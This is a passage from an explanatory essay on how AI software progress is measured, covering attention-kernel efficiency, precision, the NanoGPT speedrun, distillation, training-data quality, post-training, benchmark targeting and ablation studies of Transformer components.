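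The difficulty is that every weight depends on a sum over its whole row, which the code doesn't know until it reaches the last block. FlashAttention solves this by keeping two numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of e^(score − m). To combine two blocks, it computes

m = max(m₁, m₂)

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m)·ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m)·ℓ₂

and rescales the partial output to match. The final result is exact. Training also needs the table for the backward pass, and FlashAttention recomputes it block by block instead of storing it.

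Recomputation adds operations. In a test with the attention layers of GPT-2 medium, the number of operations rose 13%, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Whole training runs speed up less because attention is only part of the work. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a widely used implementation, and BERT-large, an earlier language model, 15% faster than the existing record.

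On a graph of loss against operations performed, FlashAttention would therefore look slightly less efficient than standard attention. If the analyst estimates compute as 6ND, the difference wouldn't show up at all.

Engineers have to redo much of this work for new chips. Nvidia's B200 does 16-bit arithmetic 2.25 times as fast as its predecessor, the H100, according to the post that introduces *FlashAttention-4*. But the number of units that compute exponentials, which the softmax needs, did not change, and neither did the bandwidth of the on-chip shared memory. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) redesigned the attention code for the B200, and it reached 1,613 trillion operations a second, or about 72% of the chip's peak.

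A newer version of FlashAttention, described in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), reached 1,787 trillion operations per second, or 79% of the chip's peak. The average gain over FlashAttention-4 was just 3% for causal attention, in which each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, as in GPT models.

### Fewer bits per number

Lower numerical precision also saves money. A 16-bit number takes half as much memory as a 32-bit one and half as long to transfer, and recent chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. A multiplication still counts as one operation, however many bits it uses.

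Rounding can harm training. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyzes such failures in runs with FlashAttention. Even a successful run may end with a slightly higher loss, since other research that Lu cites found that precision affects a model's effective number of parameters. A low-precision run can therefore make slightly less progress per operation and still cost much less.

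Faster arithmetic doesn't speed up the other steps in a computation. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) tested 4-bit attention on two Nvidia chips, the GB200 and the newer B300, which is rated 1.5 times as fast for 4-bit arithmetic. With passages of 32,768 tokens, the B300 reached 2,945 trillion operations a second, slightly fewer than the GB200's 2,998 trillion. The B300 did better on some other workloads, but other steps, such as processing the scores, had become the bottleneck, so the attention code as a whole did not become 1.5 times as fast.

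### Logical compute and physical burden

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that the C in a scaling law is best understood as "logical compute". This is the work that a model's design implies, counted as if the model used every parameter for every token and the same precision throughout. The physical burden is the time, power, hardware and engineering it takes to carry out that work. Lu expresses the burden as energy:

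P·T = C_logical / E_logical

where P is power, T is time and E_logical is the number of logical operations per joule. In the utilization example, C_logical stays at 10^25. If the chips draw the same power as before, E_logical rises by half and the energy falls by a third.

Lu divides E_logical into four factors: silicon (the chip itself), numerical (lower precision), architectural (designs such as mixture-of-experts), and systems (better code, communication and scheduling). The division is only heuristic, because the factors interact.

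Lu argues that efficiency must keep doubling because each further reduction in loss takes so much more compute. The 2025 paper uses an exponent of 0.048 and no floor on the loss, so cutting the loss by 32% takes about 3,000 times as much compute. At constant power, that much compute would take about 3,000 years without efficiency gains, or about 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years.

The distinction works well for utilization and precision, but less well for mixture-of-experts. To state such a model's logical compute, one has to compare scaling curves to find which ordinary model it matches. A graph of loss against operations performed already shows the gain from mixture-of-experts. Lu's evidence for rapid doubling also doesn't isolate the savings that such a graph misses. It includes Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, which is itself based on a count of operations, and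 a 280-fold fall in the cost of using models at the level of GPT-3.5, which had many causes.

### The ceiling on optimization

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates the gains that a count of operations misses. He guesses that optimization on fixed hardware might cut costs 20-fold starting from early, careless code, or 3-fold starting many months later, after engineers have made the easy improvements. He stresses that he is not an expert, so these figures are best taken as orders of magnitude.

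His argument that the gains have a ceiling is stronger. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, and a number cannot have less than one bit. A developer that went from 30% utilization to 100% and from 16 bits to 1 would gain about 53-fold in total, if speed rose in proportion to the bits saved. At a threefold gain per year, that would take less than four years. No developer is likely to get near that limit, so optimization on a given chip cannot sustain such a rate for long.

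New hardware keeps creating more of this work. In an example from Byrnes, a laboratory buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilization from 60% to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The laboratory might call this a 1.5-fold software gain, but an outsider sees steady utilization and a larger training run.

Byrnes would count the 1.5-fold gain as compute growth, because the larger run already includes it and multiplying by another 1.5 would count it twice. He suspects that such double-counting inflates Amodei's fourfold guess, though he can't confirm it. His rule gives the right total but doesn't show the engineers' contribution separately. Without their work, the laboratory's larger cluster would have performed a third less arithmetic.

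### A race on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, avoids this ambiguity by fixing the hardware. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a standard set of web text, and the fastest time wins. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

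Contestants can save time by cutting the number of operations or by performing them faster. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists several records that came from performing operations faster. Spreading the extra work of the Muon optimizer across the eight chips cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, and a newer version of the PyTorch software library cut it to 12.0. Later, storing intermediate results in 16 bits cut the time from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes. Together, these three changes give a 1.33-fold speedup. For a later period, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of savings that total 28 seconds, of which 9 came from engineering.

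Surprisingly, then, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) attributes only a 1.1-fold gain over the whole competition to anything other than fewer operations. The figure is uncertain because Gundlach used AI models to estimate the operation counts. It could still be consistent with the individual records, because a change that reduces the number of operations may also leave the chips less busy. For example, Muon sped up training but added overhead, which a later record reduced.

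The starting code already included FlashAttention and other optimizations. To estimate earlier gains, Gundlach compares the original GPT-2 XL, which cost $43,000–50,000 to train in 2019, with a $672 replication by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. He estimates that hardware had become about ten times cheaper per operation and that the replication used a third as many operations. That leaves a gain of roughly 2.25 times, though he warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

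His hardware figure may be too high. He uses a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, about twice the 16-bit speed given in the FlashAttention-4 post. If we use the 16-bit speed instead, hardware improved about 5.5-fold and the remaining gain is about 4-fold.

According to METR, Parker Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707-fold since the original GPT-2 on fixed hardware, while Gundlach estimates a cost reduction of about 75-fold. Both find that the number of operations fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. A count of operations misses the rest of the gain.

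| Source | Comparison | Gain that a count of operations misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Speedrun, 2024–2026 | 1.1× |
| Gundlach | GPT-2 XL and its replication, 2019–2024 | 2.25× (about 4× with the 16-bit chip speed) |
| Whitfill, as reported by METR | GPT-2 to the speedrun, 2019–2026, fixed hardware | 17–26× |
| Byrnes, guess | Optimizing early code | 20× |
| Byrnes, guess | Optimizing later code | 3× |

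The choice of baseline probably explains much of the disagreement. Gundlach starts from what GPT-2 cost on the chips available at the time, and its developers had presumably tuned their code for those chips. Whitfill keeps the hardware fixed and includes the full benefit of 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. Even his larger figure is only about 1.5-fold a year, and much of it came from improvements that developers can make only once.

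Recent savings have been small and fairly expensive. An AI system described in *Aster* (2026) cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mostly through better low-level code. In July 2026, METR estimated that each further 1% reduction costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. A race on eight chips is also weak evidence about coordinating thousands of them. Gundlach argues that much of the value of faster attention and better parallelism comes from making very large models practical to train at all.

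### Small models trained for longer

Developers also pay to run their models, and some choices that save money at that stage don't improve training. Grouped-query attention is one example. When a model writes text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token and reads them back to produce the next one. An ordinary Transformer stores a separate set of these for each of its attention heads, which perform attention in parallel. With grouped-query attention, several heads share a set, so a model with 64 heads in eight groups stores and reads an eighth as much. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that this adds to FlashAttention's savings because there is less data to move.

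Byrnes describes grouped-query attention as a compromise. A 2019 design in which all attention heads shared one set of keys and values saved more memory but performed worse, and later designs recovered most of the lost performance. A training curve would therefore show no gain from grouped-query attention, or even a small loss.

Model size has a larger effect. A model with half as many parameters needs about half as many operations for each token it processes or generates. It can match the larger model's loss if it trains on more text, and Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the amount. At the compute-optimal point, the penalty for limited parameters makes up 45% of the reducible loss and the penalty for limited text 55%. Halving the parameters multiplies the first penalty by 2^0.34, which raises it to 57% of the original reducible loss. To keep the loss the same, the text penalty must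 fall to 43%, which takes 2.4 times as many tokens. Training compute rises by only 21%, because each token needs about half as many operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute for the same loss | Apparent compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1.4 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 1/2 | 2.4 | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| 1/4 | 12 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| 1/8 | 800 | 100 | 0.01 |

The half-size model requires less total compute for training and use once users have run about 1.25 tokens through it for every token in the larger model's training data. If the larger model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, that is about 1.75 trillion tokens. But an analyst who looks only at training compute would judge the smaller model less efficient, and will underestimate software progress if developers increasingly train small models for longer.

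The table also shows that the tradeoff gets worse as models shrink. Below about a tenth of the compute-optimal size, no amount of text would be enough to match the compute-optimal model's loss. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rougher estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

### What falling prices show

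Prices reflect many of the savings that a count of training operations misses. For *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the lowest available prices for running language models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, because newer models often cost less per token but use more tokens. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models for which no earlier model had both a lower price and a higher score.

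The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on mathematics problems in the style of the AIME, an American competition. Part of this decline came from competition between companies. Looking only at open-weight models reduces that effect, because anyone can download and run them, which leaves less room for high profit margins. Their prices fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year, respectively. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices, about 1.4-fold a year, left declines of 3.2-fold (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9).

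This is the basis for the estimate of about 3-fold a year, which depends heavily on the choice of models. When the sample includes all open-weight models, the adjusted rate is 1.9-fold for mathematics and 0.85-fold for GPQA Diamond, and the GPQA Diamond rate would mean that prices rose. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers also design models for other goals, such as speed. They also cite another study's 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency as similar to their result, but that gain took two years, or about 1.8-fold a year.

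The 3.2-fold rate is similar to estimates from training compute, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as agreement between two measures. The agreement is weak evidence, because the two measures can move in opposite directions. In the table above, a quarter-size model costs about a quarter as much to run but takes nearly three times as much compute to train. A fall in price may therefore reflect heavier spending on training.

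Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running record-setting models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as a given score became cheaper to reach. The cost rose because the models were larger or did more reasoning.

### The teacher's compute

Distillation can make software progress look faster than it is, because the small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" that also took compute to train. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of BERT's training compute. An analyst who counts only the student's compute would conclude that DistilBERT took less than a thirtieth of the compute BERT did. But DistilBERT could not have been distilled without BERT, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute.

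How much of the teacher's compute to include depends on the question. A developer who is trying to catch up and can already use the teacher needs compute only for the student, so the full thirtyfold saving applies. If ten students share one teacher, each student's total, including a tenth of the teacher's compute, is 13% of BERT's, and the saving is about eightfold. A developer producing the first model at a new level of capability has to train the teacher as well, so all of the teacher's compute counts.

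Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, causes the same problem. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the teacher model that writes the text is ten times the student's size, writing the text takes more than three times as much compute as training the student on it once. The student's recorded compute is less than a quarter of the total, even without counting the teacher's own training.

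Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of using models falls threefold each year. As the best models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and reach scores that once required a much larger model. This explanation is plausible, but *The Price of Progress* doesn't separate distillation from other causes.

The evidence that distillation inflates estimates based on training compute is mixed. Adding distilled models to the *Rosetta Stone* data slightly lowered the main estimate. Epoch AI also notes that some studies found very fast progress even though they tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Excluding them reliably is hard because developers don't always disclose where their training text came from.

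## Gains from data and post-training that a loss curve leaves out

The horizontal axis of a scaling curve counts compute and leaves out chip-hours and teacher models. The fifth limitation of scaling laws as a measure of software progress concerns the vertical axis, which shows loss. Loss measures how well a model predicts one collection of text, split into tokens in one way. Developers have put much of their effort into finding better training text and into post-training, the further training that follows pretraining on large amounts of text. Loss is a poor measure of the gains from better text and hardly reflects those from post-training.

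### Loss on whose text?

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, which have only been pretrained. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Both are far below 1.69, the lowest loss that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula allows for a model of any size. This doesn't contradict the formula, because OpenAI measured the losses on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text and so has a lower minimum loss.

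The tokenizer matters too. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 bytes equally well, with a total loss of 500, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a loss of 2.0 per token and the second 2.5, so the second looks 25% worse. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference:

bits per byte = total loss / (bytes × ln 2)

This gives 0.72 for both models. Microsoft suggested using bits per byte to compare laboratories, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base, which had a loss of 0.819, directly with OpenAI's models only because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer and Microsoft had access to the test text. Losses within OpenAI's own series may not be fully comparable either, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.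 If OpenAI didn't correct for the change and the newer tokenizer uses fewer tokens for the same code, the graph understates the improvement between those models.

Even when models share a test text and a tokenizer, loss can mismeasure the gains from better training data. Loss falls when the training text becomes more like the test text, whether or not the model becomes more useful. It can also stay the same when the model does become more useful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier work in which selecting text with a quality classifier improved benchmark scores but not the loss on text considered high-quality, so a scaling law based on that loss would miss the improvement.

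### Seven recipes, seven corpora

To compare better data with better training methods, researchers need a score other than loss. In an experiment published in September 2026, Patel and Han used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They chose a representative public training recipe and a representative public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a trained classifier.

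Patel and Han used five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they varied the number of parameters to find the best balance of model size and data for the recipe and corpus being tested. All runs used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, and each point on the scaling curves is an average of at least three runs. They read the compute-equivalent gains off these curves.

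| What improved, 2019–2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

(The 15-fold total is calculated here from the yearly rate.) Patel and Han summarize this as 3.24 times as much gain from data as from recipes, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. The two gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and on a logarithmic scale data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

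They also report that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, adding one number for the recipe and one for the corpus explains 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% mixes real interactions with noise, since each combination had only one run. But multiplying the separate compute gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44, three times the joint gain over the six years. This mismatch can occur even when scores add up well, because converting a score into compute depends on how steeply each combination's own curve rises.

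The result also depends on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources that include scientific papers, program code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. They also expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText in larger runs, where OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens would run out. On a programming test, the Pile might have done better even at small scale.

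### Why only 1.57-fold a year?

A joint gain of 1.57-fold a year is much slower than the roughly 3-fold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical models. Over six years the first comes to 15-fold and the second to 729-fold. Patel and Han give several reasons for the gap:

- Their runs may be too small to show gains that grow with compute or that matter mainly for long contexts.
- They held the tokenizer fixed, and their measure leaves out savings in running a model.
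- Another choice of recipe or corpus for each year could change the result, as could another test.
- Most of their corpora are selections from the same web crawl, so the experiment says little about new sources, text written by experts or synthetic data.

All of these are plausible, though the third could move the estimate in either direction. Their error bars also leave out much of the uncertainty about tuning. They treated the learning rate as the main setting and could not search over all the others, so some recipes may have performed worse than they could have.

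Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on recipes mattered little. They argue that this work mainly made larger runs possible, by preventing failures such as exploding gradients, in which parameter updates grow out of control. Their own implementation of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on the Pile. If an old recipe fails at 10^25 FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain measured at 10^19 FLOP does not capture that failure. Gundlach makes the same point about faster attention code.

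### Data progress under another name

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had proposed an experiment of this kind in August 2025 and predicted that the datasets would matter more. He argues that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, because most of what they call algorithmic progress is better data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but is vastly more capable, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to more data that is also closer to the tasks people care about. He also cites the revenues of two data-labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which are around $1 billion each.

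The Qwen3 comparison mixes the effects of data and compute, since training on more text also takes more compute. The spending figures show what laboratories think data is worth, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge says he writes from experience and presents no detailed evidence. Patel and Han's result supports him, but only at small scale, for public corpora and one kind of test.

Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this case the best argument for the position and finds it partly convincing. If software had improved 10-fold a year, it would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too much for changes in architecture to explain. Better data could fill some of that gap. So could a few methods whose gains grow with compute, but Ho notes that capabilities kept improving during a recent year in which training compute grew little,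 and better data explains that more easily. He isn't sure that the numbers add up under either explanation.

### The same model on different text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) supports the importance of data with a larger set of experiments, using up to a thousand times Patel and Han's largest compute budget. Li, Fang and colleagues fixed the training recipe and changed only the text. They ran 416 experiments with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 2 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Their main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks, each rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100.

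Models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four well-known corpora, scored between 34.2 and 36.9. The best of these corpora, RefinedWeb, uses simple rules to remove spam and repetition. Li and colleagues then added a classifier that rates each document and kept only the top 10%. Models trained on the resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, did much better, as this comparison of models with about 7 billion parameters shows.

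| Training text | Tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2's private data | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8 |

A model trained on DCLM-Baseline beats one trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered corpus released the same year, on both CORE and MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. It does so with half the tokens and half the compute, so the efficiency gain is more than twofold. Compared with Llama 2, the DCLM-Baseline model uses a seventh of the compute and scores slightly lower on CORE but five points higher on MMLU. This second comparison isolates the effect of the data less well, because Meta's training recipe also differed.

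Li and colleagues also checked whether small experiments predict large ones. They compared ten ways of selecting data and correlated the scores at smaller scales with those of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The correlation was 0.838 for 412 million parameters, 0.956 for 1.4 billion and 0.982 for 2.8 billion. Methods that did well in small runs therefore tended to do well in larger ones, which makes small experiments worthwhile. These correlations don't show whether the gains were uniform across scales, because a correlation would stay the same if every gap between methods doubled or halved with scale.

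### When the good text runs out

Mohri and colleagues tested what happens when compute grows but the supply of text stays fixed. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the web archive behind most public corpora, and applied five filters. These ranged from a loose filter that kept about half the text to the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, which kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for increasingly long runs, repeating the text as needed.

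Training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat training on any of the five filtered versions. The results were average losses on three cleaner collections of text, so web junk in the test data doesn't explain this. Large models even learned something from documents with their words in random order. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the unfiltered text than when trained on text from any of the four looser filters.

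There are probably two reasons. A filtered corpus runs out sooner, so training has to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition than from the last. A small model also has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can train on it without forgetting what it learned from better text. Mohri and colleagues show this second effect in a simple mathematical model, where tasks interfere with one another until the model has enough capacity for all of them.

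The compute needed to reach the crossing point rises steeply with the supply of text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens to beat a model trained on the text that passed the RefinedWeb filter. With 2 billion tokens it needed about three passes, and with 10 billion about ten, so a 15-fold larger pool required roughly 150 times as many training tokens. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project a crossing at about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. That archive is 24,000 times larger than any pool they tested, so even the projection's order of magnitude is uncertain. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

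These results are consistent with the stable rankings in *DataComp-LM* because the two experiments treat the supply of text differently. Li and colleagues gave each model a pool with about 57 times as many tokens as it would train on, so a filter that keeps around 2% leaves enough for roughly one pass at every scale. Real developers don't have a pool that grows with their budgets. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take about four passes through the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline. According to research that Mohri and colleagues cite, returns diminish after about that many passes.

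The gain from a filter depends on the amount of compute, how much text is available, how large the model is and how strict the filter is. With the methods tested so far, the gain from applying a fixed strict filter to a fixed pool of text shrinks as compute grows and eventually drops below one. Developers could preserve part of the gain by loosening the filter as their compute budgets grow. Neither Patel and Han nor Mohri and colleagues measured how the gains from synthetic data, newly collected sources or expert-written text change with scale.

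This makes it risky to apply Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data to a frontier model. They suspect that data quality matters less for large models, and they suggest repeating the experiment at larger scale. The recipe's gain could instead grow with scale, so data's two-thirds share at 10^19 FLOP may not hold at 10^25 FLOP.

### Better models with the same loss

Post-training takes a base model and teaches it to follow instructions, use tools or reason through a problem before answering. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, leads to "a drastic increase in capabilities" without reducing perplexity. The base model predicts held-out text as well as before, so its position on the scaling curve doesn't change.

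OpenAI's published losses suggest how much progress a loss curve can miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a fit in which the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz observes that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. On the benchmark scale by Ho, Denain and colleagues, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was equivalent to using roughly 500 times more compute with a fixed recipe.

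His conclusion probably goes too far. The graph plots loss against release date without giving training compute, so it would miss a pretraining gain that let a later base model reach GPT-4's loss with much less compute or many fewer parameters. The losses also come from a small amount of OpenAI's own code, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Even if these problems were corrected, the loss would not reflect what reasoning training added, because it is measured before that training begins.

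### How much has post-training added?

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues devised the compute-equivalent gain to measure such improvements. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same benefit as a technique, and they usually found gains of 5- to 30-fold for single techniques. Epoch AI lists a later estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that a model without reasoning would have needed roughly ten times the training compute to match early reasoning models on GPQA's science questions and MATH's competition problems.

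Neither figure is a yearly rate, and multiplying several such figures would not produce one, because the techniques overlap. For example, a model that has learned to check its own reasoning may gain less from sampling many answers and picking the most common, because both correct the same mistakes. In its safety policy, Anthropic has estimated a 3-fold yearly gain from post-training, but Epoch AI points out that the estimate is informal and has no reasoning behind it.

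The biggest obstacle to a better estimate is that developers publish little about the compute they spend on post-training. Suppose a reasoning model matches a base model trained with ten times its pretraining compute, so the apparent gain is G = 10. If post-training cost p times as much as pretraining, the gain on all training compute is

G/(1 + p)

If p rises from 0.01 to 1 over a few years while G stays at 10, the real saving falls from 9.9 to 5, but an analyst who counts only pretraining will see no change. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which neither version of the formula includes.

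Reinforcement learning makes the categories even harder to separate. To teach reasoning, developers have a model attempt problems with checkable answers, then train it to make the successful attempts more likely. *The sample efficiency black hole* describes this as a kind of synthetic data generation that uses compute to find good examples for the model to learn from. A model may produce hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single problem. The resulting improvement could count as a gain from compute, data or algorithms, depending on how one defines each category.

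These gains may grow with scale, because training can reinforce a success only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a small model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing a success. A larger model that solves it once in a hundred attempts is almost certain to succeed several times. The small model learns practically nothing, so the gain from reinforcement learning might be a factor close to one for the small model and a large factor for the larger one.

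Forethought cites several studies in which performance from reinforcement learning plateaus at a much lower level on small models, but calls the evidence suggestive and knows of no work that shows how the gain depends on compute. An experiment to measure this would be hard to design because the result of reinforcement learning also depends on all the data and training that came before it. In addition, its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

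### Training for the test

Because loss misses these gains, estimates of them have to rely on benchmarks, which introduce a different error. Developers know which tests their customers and competitors will look at, and they can choose training data that resembles those tests. In Millidge's comparison, Qwen3 is like a student coached for years on exam questions, while Llama 2 would probably do better on obscure forum posts from 2008. Few people would want a model for that, but the example shows that benchmark scores can depend as much on the choice of training data as on the model's ability to learn.

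Some of this happens without any intention to cheat. The classifier used to filter DCLM-Baseline was trained with answers to instructions and popular Reddit explanations as its examples of good text. When Li and colleagues instead used examples like those in GPT-3's training data, such as Wikipedia and books, the CORE score fell from 41.0 to 37.5. Models may learn more from explanatory text, but it also looks more like a set of questions and answers. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that a simple measure of how closely a corpus matches a benchmark's vocabulary predicts the scores of models trained on that corpus.

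Resemblance to a test is different from contamination, where the test questions themselves appear in the training data. Li and colleagues removed the matches they found for MMLU questions in DCLM-Baseline and trained again, and the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. Leaked questions therefore don't explain the dataset's advantage on MMLU, but the check can't detect text that merely covers the same subjects in the same style.

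A small distortion in a test score becomes a large one when the score is converted into compute. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times more compute went with a 0.79 increase in the log-odds of the score. At that slope, a developer who lifts a model from 60% to 70% with training data aimed at the test will appear to have made a 3.6-fold efficiency gain. If developers target tests a little more closely every year, the error looks like steady software progress. A constant amount of targeting would distort comparisons between companies but not the trend.

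Ho thinks that tuning to benchmarks should make people only slightly more skeptical of estimates of fast progress, because models do generalize somewhat beyond the tests. He admits that he can't put a number on the effect. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by scoring old and new models on questions written after both were trained, in subjects that developers had no reason to target. If the newer model's gain were much smaller on these questions, most of the original gain would have come from tuning to the benchmarks.

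## Experiments on whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Most of the limitations described so far lead analysts to underestimate software progress. Algorithmic gains that grow with compute can lead them to overestimate it, because an analyst whose formula assumes the gains are the same at every scale will attribute the effects of added compute to new algorithms.

The size of this error is hard to estimate from records of released models, because newer models also tend to use more compute. Researchers can instead train models with old and new methods at several scales and see whether the gap between the methods widens. Gundlach and colleagues did this for some of the main language-model methods of the past decade, to find out how much of the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues they could account for. Some of their figures changed between the first version of the paper, from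 November 2025, and the current one, from November 2026.

### Taking a Transformer apart

An ablation removes or reverts one component of a system to see how much it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer, swapped in older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the gains were small. In the current version, the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. Efficiency improved by 87% when normalization, which keeps the numbers passing through the network in a stable range, was applied before each attention step instead of after it. Replacing the older LayerNorm method with the simpler RMSNorm added only 9%. Training with AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as training with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). According to the first version, no single change improved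 efficiency by as much as fourfold.

The gains also overlapped. In the current version, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Two improvements may fix the same problem, such as unstable training, which leaves less for the second to fix. Patel and Han found a similar shortfall when they combined newer recipes with newer text. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore tend to overstate total progress.

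For improvements they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues relied on earlier studies. The first version starts with a 6.28-fold gain for replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer, then multiplies it by 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. This gives a total gain of about 60-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate is more than 350 times larger.

### Three designs at eight sizes

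One possible explanation is that some gains are much larger at the scale of real models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained a one-layer LSTM of the kind used before 2017, a modern Transformer, and an older-style Transformer, each at eight widths. The older-style model used the normalization, activation function, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of the first Transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues trained all three designs on the same cleaned web text, in passages of 128 tokens. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would fall short of the best ratio of data to model size. They tuned the learning rate at four or more model sizes, with equal effort for each design, and used the trend to set it at the other sizes.

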